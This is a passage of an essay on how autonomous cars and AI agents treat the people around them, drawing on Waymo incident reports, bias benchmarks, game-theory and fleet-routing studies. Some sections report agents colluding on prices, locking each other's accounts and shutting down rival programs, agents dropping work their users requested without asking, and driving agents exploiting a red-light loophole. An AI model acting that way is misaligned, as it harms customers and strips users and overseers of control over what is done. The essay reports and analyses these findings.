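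Another approach is to accommodate people sooner. The robot in *Look Further* (2026), built for apartment buildings, begins to move aside when a person is still 8 meters away. To shift 1 meter sideways over that distance, a robot has to turn only about 7 degrees, compared with 27 degrees if it waits until the person is 2 meters away. The early turn is a small adjustment for the robot and gives the person more time to see what it is doing.

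### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo's robotaxis were long known for their politeness. They would wait at stop signs for other drivers to go first, and could get stuck behind a parked car. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*).

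Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco, and that overly passive cars become disruptive. He also pointed out that the rules of the road can conflict. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but also shouldn't obstruct traffic, so most people stuck behind a stopped delivery truck cross the line to get around it. Waymo's cars now do the same. One regular passenger, who had once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car, told Bindley she was now happy to take a Waymo downtown.

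Other people were less pleased. A man in a crosswalk was startled when a Waymo car began accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front end. At a four-way stop, another Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signaling. Police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't ticket it because California law at the time didn't let them cite a car without a driver. Earlier, in 2024, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler filmed Waymo cars driving past him when he tried to cross at a marked crosswalk.

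Crossing a double line to pass a truck harms nobody if the other lane is empty. Going out of turn at a four-way stop takes the turn from the driver entitled to it, so it is exploitation by the standard set out earlier. Waymo uses "assertive" to describe driving that gets traffic moving, but some of these complaints are about cars that went out of turn.

The time of the people behind the car matters, but counting it can justify putting the person in front at more risk. In the merge game, an agent that cares only about its own payoff should approach slowly unless the chance that the other driver goes is below about 1%. Suppose four cars are waiting behind it, and each loses 1 point from a slow approach, as the agent does. If the agent counts their time as well, it should go at full speed as long as that chance is below about 5%. If it also counts what the other driver would lose in a crash,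 the limit falls to about 2.5%. A company that hears mainly from passengers and delayed motorists could easily leave out the other driver's loss.

### The crash record

Waymo announced safety figures on September 24, 2026, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Waymo's safety page breaks down the injury crashes by type.

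| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo cars |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 |
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 |

The human figures come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary widely within a city. It also adjusts the human injury figures for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method, and researchers can download the data.

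The comparison still has weaknesses. According to Quartz (2026), analysts noted of an earlier release that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Waymo acknowledges that it can't adjust for the time of day, and that the share of unreported crashes may differ between cities. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo compares its cars with a sober, attentive driver only in simulation. Even so, these problems seem far too small to account for an 82% reduction.

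Waymo's improvement over human drivers was smallest for rear-end crashes. They make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Caution might contribute to these crashes, since a car that brakes when a human wouldn't could surprise the driver behind it. But the figures include crashes regardless of fault, and this breakdown doesn't show how often the Waymo was in front.

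It is harder to tell how assertiveness has affected safety, because Waymo reports cumulative totals that mix polite and assertive driving. The previous comparable figures ran through December 2025 and covered 170.7 million miles, with five pedestrian injury crashes. The newer release adds about 100 million miles, most of them from 2026, and only two more such crashes. That is reassuring, since one would expect more aggressive driving to hurt more pedestrians. But two crashes are very few to judge by, the change in style began before December, and other software improvements could have hidden any harm.

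The figures also leave out much of what people complain about. They don't include near misses, or incidents like the one where a man found a car accelerating behind him. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, so the figures would also leave out a collision between two human drivers swerving around a stalled Waymo. Crash rates don't measure how long a car kept other people waiting.

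### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to go, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The company said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sent so many requests that the remote staff fell behind, and cars stopped in the road while waiting for a response.

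The best account of the consequences is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed with a state regulator in February. Waymo had disclosed that 829 of its cars were operating in the affected area, and that they came to a halt for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on without anybody having to retrieve it. (The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is probably the number of stoppages.)

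A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a city transit vehicle for 41. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo out of the way of other crews, and another Waymo blocked a crew heading to a different fire. Emergency dispatchers, already handling about 40% more calls than usual, phoned Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

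Asking a human for help is often a sensible precaution for one car, but it can fail badly when hundreds of cars running the same software need help at once. Suppose 800 cars each request help once an hour, and ten employees can together answer 20 requests a minute. About 13 requests arrive each minute, so the staff can keep up. If a power cut makes each car request help after every ten minutes of driving, the staff can get to each car only once every 40 minutes, and the car spends 30 of those minutes waiting. These numbers are invented because Waymo declined to tell a city hearing in March 2026 how many remote operators it has per car. It also declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

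Waymo apologized at the hearing and described changes to its software, its hotline training and how it prioritizes problems. Reuters' *Waymo vows to improve emergency response protocols after San Francisco power outage* (2025) reports that the company had already promised updates to help its cars cross intersections more decisively. Those updates should reduce requests. But San Francisco officials worry that an earthquake could produce a larger surge and block the roads that ambulances and evacuees need. They want regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet. They also want public access to data on stoppages, which Waymo has asked the state to keep confidential.

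### Passing stopped school buses

In Austin, Texas, Waymo's cars made the opposite mistake. State law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. The city's school district, Austin ISD, complained in late 2025 that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. One car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the violations came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem.

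Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December to update their software, but Education Week (2026) reports that the violations continued. The district had documented 23 by January 23, when the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car stopped for a bus on January 12 and sent a question to a remote employee in Michigan, who wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Another reported violation, two days later, involved a bus on a special-needs route.

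The car deferred to a human who made a mistake. In the off-switch game, asking a person is worthwhile only if their answers are reliable enough, and here an employee had to judge the scene from hundreds of miles away. A car that is unsure about a school bus should stay where it is until the bus's signals are off, whatever the employee answers, because waiting delays its passenger by a minute or two and going could kill a child.

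None of these incidents involved a collision, and Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Human drivers break this law too. Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus on January 12. But a fault in shared software can keep causing the same violation across a city until engineers fix it.

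The district had asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, as the autonomous-vehicle safety specialist Phil Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Stopping would have been an unusually easy precaution, since the company wouldn't have needed to predict what any child would do. Its passengers would have had to find another ride for a few hours on school days, but Waymo kept its service running and left the children with the risk.

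Assertive driving may not have caused the violations, since the software may have misread the buses. The violations have also continued. Talk1370, an Austin radio station, reported that the NTSB had added another incident to its investigation, in which a Waymo passed a bus on March 25, 2026, while children were boarding.

### Who bears the errors

In one American study, Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white ones for a driver to yield. Some engineers now want language models to make driving decisions because these models have learned a lot about unusual situations, but they may also have learned people's prejudices.

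To test this, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called FairYield (*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, 2026). They wrote 3,157 descriptions of real traffic scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They made copies that differed only in a detail about the pedestrian, such as age, religion or disability, and asked four language models whether the car should stop.

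Qwen-3, a small open model, was the most biased. It stopped for 92% of pedestrians whose gender the description omitted, but only 61% of those described as female. It stopped about 70% of the time for most groups, but only 10% of the time for pedestrians described as paralyzed. Llama-3.1 stopped almost every time, though its rate was 95% for pedestrians described as paralyzed. GPT-4o also stopped almost every time, and its rates differed between groups by only about half a percentage point. Disability was the most consistent source of bias across the models.

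The result for paralyzed pedestrians may have an innocent explanation. A model may infer that a paralyzed person can't walk into the road and so isn't about to cross. That would still be a dangerous mistake, because many paralyzed people use wheelchairs.

The researchers also tested models that look at images. They chose scenes that a model had itself labeled as showing a pedestrian who meant to cross and a car that needed to stop, then separately asked that model whether the car should stop. The models usually answered no. Qwen-2.5-VL answered yes for 7% of the people it classified as fair-skinned and for none of those it classified as dark-skinned. This test is weaker than the one with written descriptions, because the pictures differed in ways other than skin tone.

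The benchmark shows that such biases exist, but not how common they are on the road. Most of the models were small, GPT-4o is now old, and all of them were answering questions about text or still images rather than driving.

Yoldas and colleagues suggest removing personal details before a model decides, since most models yielded more often without them. This may be difficult, because the program they used to describe the scenes mentioned the pedestrian's gender more than 250 times without being asked. It could also harm disabled people, because a car should account for somebody being blind or needing longer to cross, even though it has no use for details such as religion. A better rule would let personal details make the car more careful but never less.

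Waymo's published figures don't show whether disabled people and children bear more of the errors. They separate pedestrians from cyclists but don't include how many of the seven injured pedestrians were children or used wheelchairs. Even with that breakdown, seven cases would be weak evidence.

Averages would not reveal a case described by Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto. She tested several driving models in simulation on a friend who pushes her wheelchair backward with her feet, and every model ran the friend over. The developers thought the models needed more data on wheelchair users, but after training on it, the models ran her over with greater confidence, presumably because nearly everybody in the new examples was moving forward. This is one person's account, not a measured error rate, but it shows how more data on a group can make a car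 more dangerous to an unusual member of it. It would have been safer for the car to detect that she wasn't moving as predicted and slow down.

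## Does cooperation among copies disadvantage people?

Cooperation between agents can harm people outside the group, even if none of the agents intends to. When two cars from one fleet use a private rule to decide who merges first, both benefit and other people are rarely worse off. But when agents working for rival shops agree on a price, the shops' customers pay more.

### Cooperating with whoever is similar

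Two agents may be able to cooperate simply because they know they are alike. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) shows how this could work in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, so two self-interested players normally get 1 each. Suppose instead that two companies each send a program to play for them. Before choosing, each program receives a number that measures how different the two programs are, and cooperates only if that number is no higher than its threshold θ. The number is

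|θ₁ − θ₂| + Z

where Z is random noise between 0 and 1, separate for each program. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate.

If one company tries to cheat by lowering its threshold to 0.9, the programs differ by 0.1 before the noise. Its own program then cooperates 80% of the time, and the other company's program cooperates 90% of the time. The company gets 3 whenever the other program cooperates, plus 1 whenever its own defects, so it earns 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.9 on average. It would have earned 3 if it had left the threshold alone.

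A person has no threshold for the agent to compare with its own. If the measure puts her more than 1 away, the agent defects.

| The agent meets | Agent gets | Other side gets |
|---|---|---|
| A copy | 3 | 3 |
| A person who cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| A person who defects | 1 | 1 |

The person who cooperates does worst, although she made the same choice as the copy. The agent responds to how similar its partner is, so her cooperation doesn't change how it treats her. It would treat her like the copy only if its designer added another rule, such as "cooperate with people" or "cooperate with anybody who cooperated last time". Some people would take advantage of the first rule, and the second only works if the agent and the person meet again.

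Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that, with a suitable measure of similarity, agents can sustain any outcome that gives each side at least its security value. In the proof, each agent does its part if it meets the program it expects, and otherwise holds the other player to its security value. In the merge game, the agent would hold a person to that minimum by going at random about once in 35 merges, which leaves her with a payoff of about 0.03 whether she goes or waits. The threat is meant to deter companies from changing their programs, but the agent would also punish a stranger who had never heard of the arrangement.

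The training raises a similar concern. Agents that started with random strategies and learned by responding to each other generally ended up defecting. To get even partial cooperation, the researchers first trained agents to cooperate with copies and defect against randomly generated strategies. People don't behave at random, but this training gives an agent no reason to treat an unfamiliar person better than an unfamiliar program.

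### Fleets that share the road with human drivers

A fleet of cars can affect traffic across a whole town, not just the drivers next to each car. Rafał Kucharski's group at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków has simulated this in several studies.

In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated traffic on the streets of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. Each of 1,200 human drivers chose among three routes every day and learned from the travel times. After 1,000 days, self-driving cars replaced 377 of the drivers. The cars learned for 3,000 days while the remaining drivers kept their old habits, and then both groups learned for another 2,000 days. The cars didn't communicate, and the researchers varied only what the cars were rewarded for. The table shows how travel times had changed by the end.

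| What each car tried to do | Human drivers | Self-driving cars | Everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten its own trip (selfish) | 0.70% longer | 4.57% shorter | 0.96% shorter |
| Shorten its own and the fleet's trips | 0.71% longer | 4.28% shorter | 0.86% shorter |
| Shorten its own and everybody's trips (social) | 0.66% longer | 4.21% shorter | 0.87% shorter |
| Shorten everybody's trips (altruistic) | 0.27% shorter | 23.06% longer | 7.06% longer |
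| Lengthen human drivers' trips (malicious) | 5.43% longer | 36.29% longer | 15.12% longer |

The selfish cars crowded onto the best routes, and some human drivers moved to worse ones. The average delay was about 8 seconds on a 20-minute trip. Adding the fleet's travel time to each car's goal made almost no difference to human drivers, so the delay seems to come from competition for road space rather than from cars helping each other.

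The social goal hardly helped people either. One car has little effect on an average over many vehicles, so it probably couldn't learn which of its choices were causing delays. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, gave each car a clearer signal by rerunning the day's traffic without it:

reward = −(own travel time) − β × (others' total time with the car − their total time without it)

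One version of Sun and colleagues' courtesy term used the same comparison, but for a single driver. In a simulation of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 1,035 vehicles, 40% of them self-driving, selfish cars made human trips 1.7% longer than before the self-driving cars were introduced. With β at 0.1, the increase fell to 1.1%, and the self-driving cars' own trips were no longer than before the change. Raising β to 0.2 reduced the increase for human drivers by only another 0.1 percentage points and lengthened the self-driving cars' trips by 1.3. The simulated human drivers couldn't change their habits in response.

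Considerate cars may be hard to sell, because a passenger in a hurry would choose a taxi company with selfish ones. When only the tenth of the cars whose routes mattered most were given the extra term, those cars saved no time, while the selfish cars saved about 4%.

Cars in a fleet can also coordinate. *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,000 drivers who can cross a river by two routes. Route A takes 5 minutes when empty but clogs easily, and route B takes 15 minutes but has more room. The fleet's operator knows exactly how many human drivers will take each route that day, and divides its cars between the routes to minimize the fleet's total travel time.

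Suppose 67% of human drivers take route A and don't react to the fleet. The researchers' formula for congestion then gives these average times:

| Fleet size | Fleet cars sent on route A | Fleet's average trip | Human drivers' average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 15.2 min |
| 50 | 50 | 14.4 min | 15.4 min |
| 500 | 308 | 15.1 min | 14.8 min |

The small fleet sends every car down route A, the faster route, and slows the people already on it. The large fleet would mostly slow itself by doing that, so it sends 192 cars down the longer route B, which leaves human drivers more space on route A. In the full simulations, where people did react, the fleet switched from slowing human drivers to helping them when it made up about a quarter of traffic. Cooperation within a large fleet can therefore help outsiders, although in this example the fleet's passengers on route B travel for 18 minutes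 and those on route A for 13.

Large malicious fleets made traffic worse for everybody, including themselves. But when drivers could switch between driving themselves and joining the fleet, fleets that deliberately delayed human drivers tended to end up with the largest market share, so an operator might profit from making it unpleasant for people to drive themselves.

### Models that prefer machine-written text

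People also use language models to choose products, papers and job applicants. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked five models to recommend one of two items that differed only in whether a person or a language model had written the description. They used 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, and showed each pair in both orders. They also asked human research assistants to choose, since the machine-written text might have been better.

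| Item | People chose GPT-4's text | Models chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 36% | 89% |
| Research paper | 61% | 78% |
| Film | 58% | 70% |

The gap for products is striking, but there were only 13 human raters and the models are now old. When GPT-3.5 wrote the film summaries, people and models chose its version about equally often. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) define the bias as the extent to which models' preference for machine text exceeds people's. They suggest that a familiar style may create a "halo effect", where the model takes the style as a sign that the product is good.

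The models don't seem to have been favoring their own copies. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the data and found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general tastes would predict, which could easily be chance. A difference of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the question has commercial importance for him.)

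In hiring, a model's preference for its own text can keep people from getting interviews. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several models rewrite 2,245 human-written résumés and then judge the results. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. Telling the model to ignore a résumé's origin, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced this preference over human text by 17% to 63%.

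AI agents can prefer AI-written text without favoring the interests of machines. The seller of a product with an AI-written description is still a person, and so is the applicant with an AI-polished résumé. The people who lose are those who can't or won't use the same tools. But Laurito and colleagues worry that if AI agents start trading independently, the same preference could lead them to deal mostly with each other.

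Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested whether AI agents favor other agents over people. They put 64 agents into two groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients, where giving one more meant giving the other less. The agents favored their own group when the other group also consisted of agents, but not when the researchers told them that everyone in the other group was human. This is some evidence against a general loyalty to machines, although points in a game are worth nothing to a model. The researchers also report that the bias can return when an agent is unsure whether it is dealing with a human, which will often be the case online.

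### When agents settle matters among themselves

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) contains a clearer example of cooperation at other people's expense. Three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. This required no ill will toward customers, because each agent earned more if nobody started a price war.

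In another experiment, three copies of a model were each told to convert the same software to a different programming language, and none knew about the others. Each copy assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began locking each other's accounts and shutting down each other's programs. Most runs with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce.

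A truce among agents can also exclude their users from the decision. In many of the successful runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned the work their users had requested. The three sets of orders were incompatible, so not all of them could be followed, but the agents chose which to drop without asking the users.

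Similar agents don't always cooperate. Anthropic reports that agents playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which reduced their own rewards. In another test, agents competing for limited computing capacity submitted 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Similarly, during the San Francisco power cut, too many Waymo cars sent requests for help at once.

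### Training as if nobody will react

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual way of building AI makes such failures likely. Developers train models on fixed data, optimize them for a fixed reward and test them on fixed benchmarks. According to the paper, this assumes that the world doesn't change in response to the model, that conditions after release will match those in training, and that other people and agents are just patterns to predict.

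Once a company releases a model, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it. The more aggressively the model exploits their habits, the more reason they have to change them. In the merge game, an agent whose records show that only 1% of drivers fail to give way would expect a payoff of 1.97 from committing to go. If drivers get tired of this and 3% start holding their ground, its expected payoff falls to −0.09. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that even an agent that follows its instructions perfectly can contribute to a bad outcome for everybody, though they expect the standard methods to keep working in narrow domains.

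The best reply is that training on fixed data doesn't necessarily leave a model ignorant of how others react. Human writing often describes people bargaining, retaliating and making peace, and a capable model can learn from that. Chirra and colleagues' programs worked well with partners they had never met, and Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce. Trivedi and colleagues also build much of their conclusion into their definition, since their extreme case is an AI that can predict everything except responses to its own release, which real models may be able to predict.

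This reply convincingly answers the claim that such training is unlikely to produce agents that can cooperate, but it offers people less reassurance. Mythos 5 often locked the other agents out before making peace with them, and those agents could respond as quickly as it could. Trivedi and colleagues point out that people may need months or years to learn new skills or pass new laws, while a company can change a model in days. An agent can also anticipate people's behavior and still leave them worse off. Jamróz and colleagues' fleet operator predicted human drivers' choices perfectly, and a small selfish fleet used those predictions to save time at the drivers' expense.

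## Can training produce the intended treatment?

After deciding how an agent should treat people, designers still have to get it to behave that way. Training reinforces whatever earned reward in the simulator, whether or not the designer intended it. If a self-driving car trains with copies of itself that always brake for it, a reward for quick merging teaches it to push in. Designers have tried to correct this by using recordings of people, people's approval and written reasons in training.

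### Keeping an agent close to human play

Much of the early work on human data used Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players need one another's support. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, and an order to support an attack works only if it matches the attack exactly, so two players who want to cooperate will fail if they expect different attacks.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested DORA, a Diplomacy program that learned without human data. SearchBot is an earlier program built on records of human games. Each test game put one copy of an agent against six copies of another. If all seven played equally well, each would average a score of 14.3%.

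| Lone player | Six opponents | Lone player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| Agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

A lone SearchBot did far worse among DORAs than a lone DORA did among SearchBots, so DORA isn't a weak player. But it also did badly among copies of DORA from a second training run that differed only in its random starting point. DORA's habits were evidently arbitrary, and human players had no way to know them.

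Starting from human play doesn't keep an agent there. In their 2022 work, Bakhtin and colleagues found that an agent trained first on human games drifted away from human moves as self-play went on. They therefore kept a penalty in place throughout training:

score = expected reward − λ × D

D = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent makes move a, and τ(a) is the probability that a model that imitates human players makes it. D is zero if the two always match and large if the agent often does things that people almost never do. The weight λ sets how much D matters.

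Suppose that in nine of ten recorded merges, the car that arrived first goes and the other waits. Copies of an agent could follow that rule or its opposite, and either would earn them 2 each on average. D is 0.11 for the human rule and 2.30 for the opposite one, so with λ at 0.1, the human rule scores 1.99 and the opposite scores 1.77. When conventions tie on reward, a small penalty is enough to favor the human one, and it barely lowers the agent's score. A large penalty also makes the agent copy habits that reduce its reward, including people's mistakes.

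Their agent, Diplodocus, assumed that other players varied in how closely they stuck to human habits, and usually chose its own moves with the smallest λ in that range. The researchers tested it in a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people who didn't know which player was the program. The best version of Diplodocus averaged 27% and ranked first among the 43 players with at least five games, while DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, but its lead over DORA is large.

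Another program in the tournament had learned the best replies to a plain imitation of human players, much as Carroll and colleagues' cooking agent did. Its average score among people was 23%, which isn't clearly worse than Diplodocus's. Against a mixed group of programs, however, it scored 18%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the training, which fits an agent too closely to an imitation that blunders more than people do.

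Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all three picked a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with. The agent was still trying to win, though. The penalty makes an agent's behavior familiar to people, but the formula does not reward the agent for how well those people do.

### Half an hour of recorded driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied the same idea to cars. They trained simulated drivers by self-play, with a penalty for departing from an imitation based on just 30 minutes of recorded driving. They measured the distance in the other direction, as Σ τ(a) log(τ(a)/π(a)), which mainly penalized the agent for ruling out actions people sometimes take. A car earned 1 for reaching its destination in time and nothing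 otherwise. A car that crashed lost its chance of that reward but received no penalty for the damage to the other car.

They then tested the agents on 10,000 new scenes from Waymo's public dataset. In some tests the surrounding cars repeated their recorded movements, and in others copies of the agent drove every car.

| Training | Reached destination, recorded traffic | Collided, recorded traffic | Collided, own copies |
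|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44% | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| Self-play | 67% | 27.3% | 8.9% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 76% | 14.7% | 6.4% |
| Practice in recorded traffic with human penalty | 73% | 11.4% | 10.3% |

In recorded traffic, adding the human penalty to self-play nearly halved its collisions, though only to about the level of plain imitation. The agent trained with the penalty reached its destination far more often than the imitation agent, but none of these agents was close to fit for a real road.

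A successor, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt et al., 2026), came close to solving that part of the problem. It used about 140 times as much simulated driving and subtracted 1 from the reward for a crash or for leaving the road. With this training, self-play alone caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes with recorded traffic. Adding half an hour of human data cut this to 0.7%, and sixty times as much data did no better. The remaining collisions were also milder, and 2% of them involved a change in speed of more than 15 mph, compared with 23% for self-play alone.

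The agents with human data left more room, avoided cutting in and yielded more at intersections, but they took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for the plain agents. Cornelisse and colleagues trace the plain agents' hurry to discounting, a standard feature of reinforcement learning that makes later rewards worth less. If a reward loses 1% of its value every tenth of a second, it keeps 68% of its value after 3.8 seconds and 53% after 6.4. Designers mostly use discounting for technical reasons. Human drivers usually just want to arrive on time, but discounting gave the car an incentive to push past people to save less than three seconds.

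Both studies took their human data from the Waymo car that carried the sensors, because its movements were recorded most accurately. The half hour of data may therefore reflect Waymo's software or its trained test drivers more than ordinary motorists. Ordinary motorists also have faults. One American study, for example, found that drivers kept Black pedestrians waiting longer. If the recordings show the same pattern, an agent penalized for departing from them will tend to repeat it.

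### Learning to drive among reckless strangers

Training may not require human recordings. In the Apple paper *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained an AI driver for 1.6 billion kilometers in a simulator called Gigaflow without showing it any human driving. It then beat specialized programs on three standard driving benchmarks. On one of them, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that it caused and could have avoided only five.

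The surrounding cars in that benchmark followed paths recorded from human drivers, but a simple program controlled their speed, so the result shows that the agent could cope with unfamiliar programs on human routes. The paper's figure of 3 million kilometers between incidents comes from traffic made up entirely of copies of the agent, all set to put safety first.

The agents probably succeeded partly because the engineers wrote some human conventions into the reward. Agents earned reward for staying centered in the lane and aligned with it, and lost reward for running red lights or stop signs. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's self-play cars had no such guidance and could have learned to drive on either side of the road.

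The other likely reason is the variety of drivers. Gigaflow gave each simulated driver its own random weights for these rewards, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. The agent could see other cars' positions and speeds but not their weights or destinations. Suppose 5% of drivers at the merge go no matter what, and the rest wait for a car on their left. An agent on the left that goes without looking earns 3 − 103 × 0.05 = −2.15 on average, and one that yields earns 0.05. Practicing with drivers whose recklessness it can't see therefore teaches the agent to watch what the other driver does before going.

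Later work suggests that variety matters more than the extra rewards. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained self-play drivers with fixed rewards for up to 100 billion steps. These drivers caused almost no collisions with each other but about ten times as many with cars run by a simple car-following program, and more training didn't steadily lower that rate. Adding reward terms for comfort and lane position widened the gap. Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's random reward weights with overcoming this problem, but they didn't test Gigaflow's driver themselves.

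Variety in training still doesn't teach an agent who should yield. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving agents in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on real streets. They gave no reward for yielding at the lines where a side road meets a main road. In 63 test scenes, two copies of an agent approached such a junction on course to collide. They never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. When the researchers hid the lines from the cars, the outcome changed in only one scene.

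The copies had settled who goes first by some rule that the people of Tartu don't know. A human driver on the main road would expect the car on the side road to wait. Counting collisions among copies would never reveal this problem.

Pedestrians fared worse. The car stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. It stopped for 14% of those already crossing, passed behind 71%, and drove in front of the other 15%. Passing behind someone avoids a collision, but few people would like it. Sisask and colleagues had given the car no reward for letting pedestrians cross, and the simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths, so the car never encountered one that hesitated or jumped back. Gigaflow's pedestrians could react, but according to *SHRED* (2026), they moved with the same bicycle-like dynamics as its cars. *SHRED* trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, giving each type its own way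 of moving and its own rewards.

The Tartu cars also learned to exploit a loophole. The simulator marked a red light with a line across the lane entering the intersection and penalized cars for crossing it. Some cars swerved into the oncoming lane to go around the line. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed, and most of the rest came from a mismatch between two simulators' rules. The model was a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, so a larger one might do better, but it could also find more loopholes. The researchers think they need to write some traffic rules into the reward or add human data.

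Engineers can also check an agent's choices after training. PlusAI (2026), which makes self-driving software for trucks, uses self-play to rehearse encounters with other drivers. A separate safety program then screens the planned paths for collisions before the truck follows one. Such a check could catch a dangerous merge, but it wouldn't stop a truck from taking someone else's turn if there was enough room.

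### What recorded traffic leaves out

A replayed car follows its recorded path whatever the agent does. If the agent merges in front of it with a reasonable gap, the car doesn't slow down as a real driver would, and may hit the agent from behind. Researchers allow for this by counting only collisions the agent caused.

Replay can also make an agent look better than it is. If the agent's car darts through a gap with half a meter to spare, the recorded driver doesn't brake, swerve or arrive late, so the test registers a success. A driver who could react might have slammed on the brakes. Replay therefore can't measure how much an agent inconveniences people or show whether they would learn to take advantage of it.

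An agent trained in replayed traffic can also become very good at avoiding recorded cars, which never respond to it, but collide more often among cars that do. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents this way, the agents caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of replayed scenes, less than half the rate of the best agent trained with copies and human data. Among their own copies, which do react, the agents' rate was 0.8% to 1.2%.

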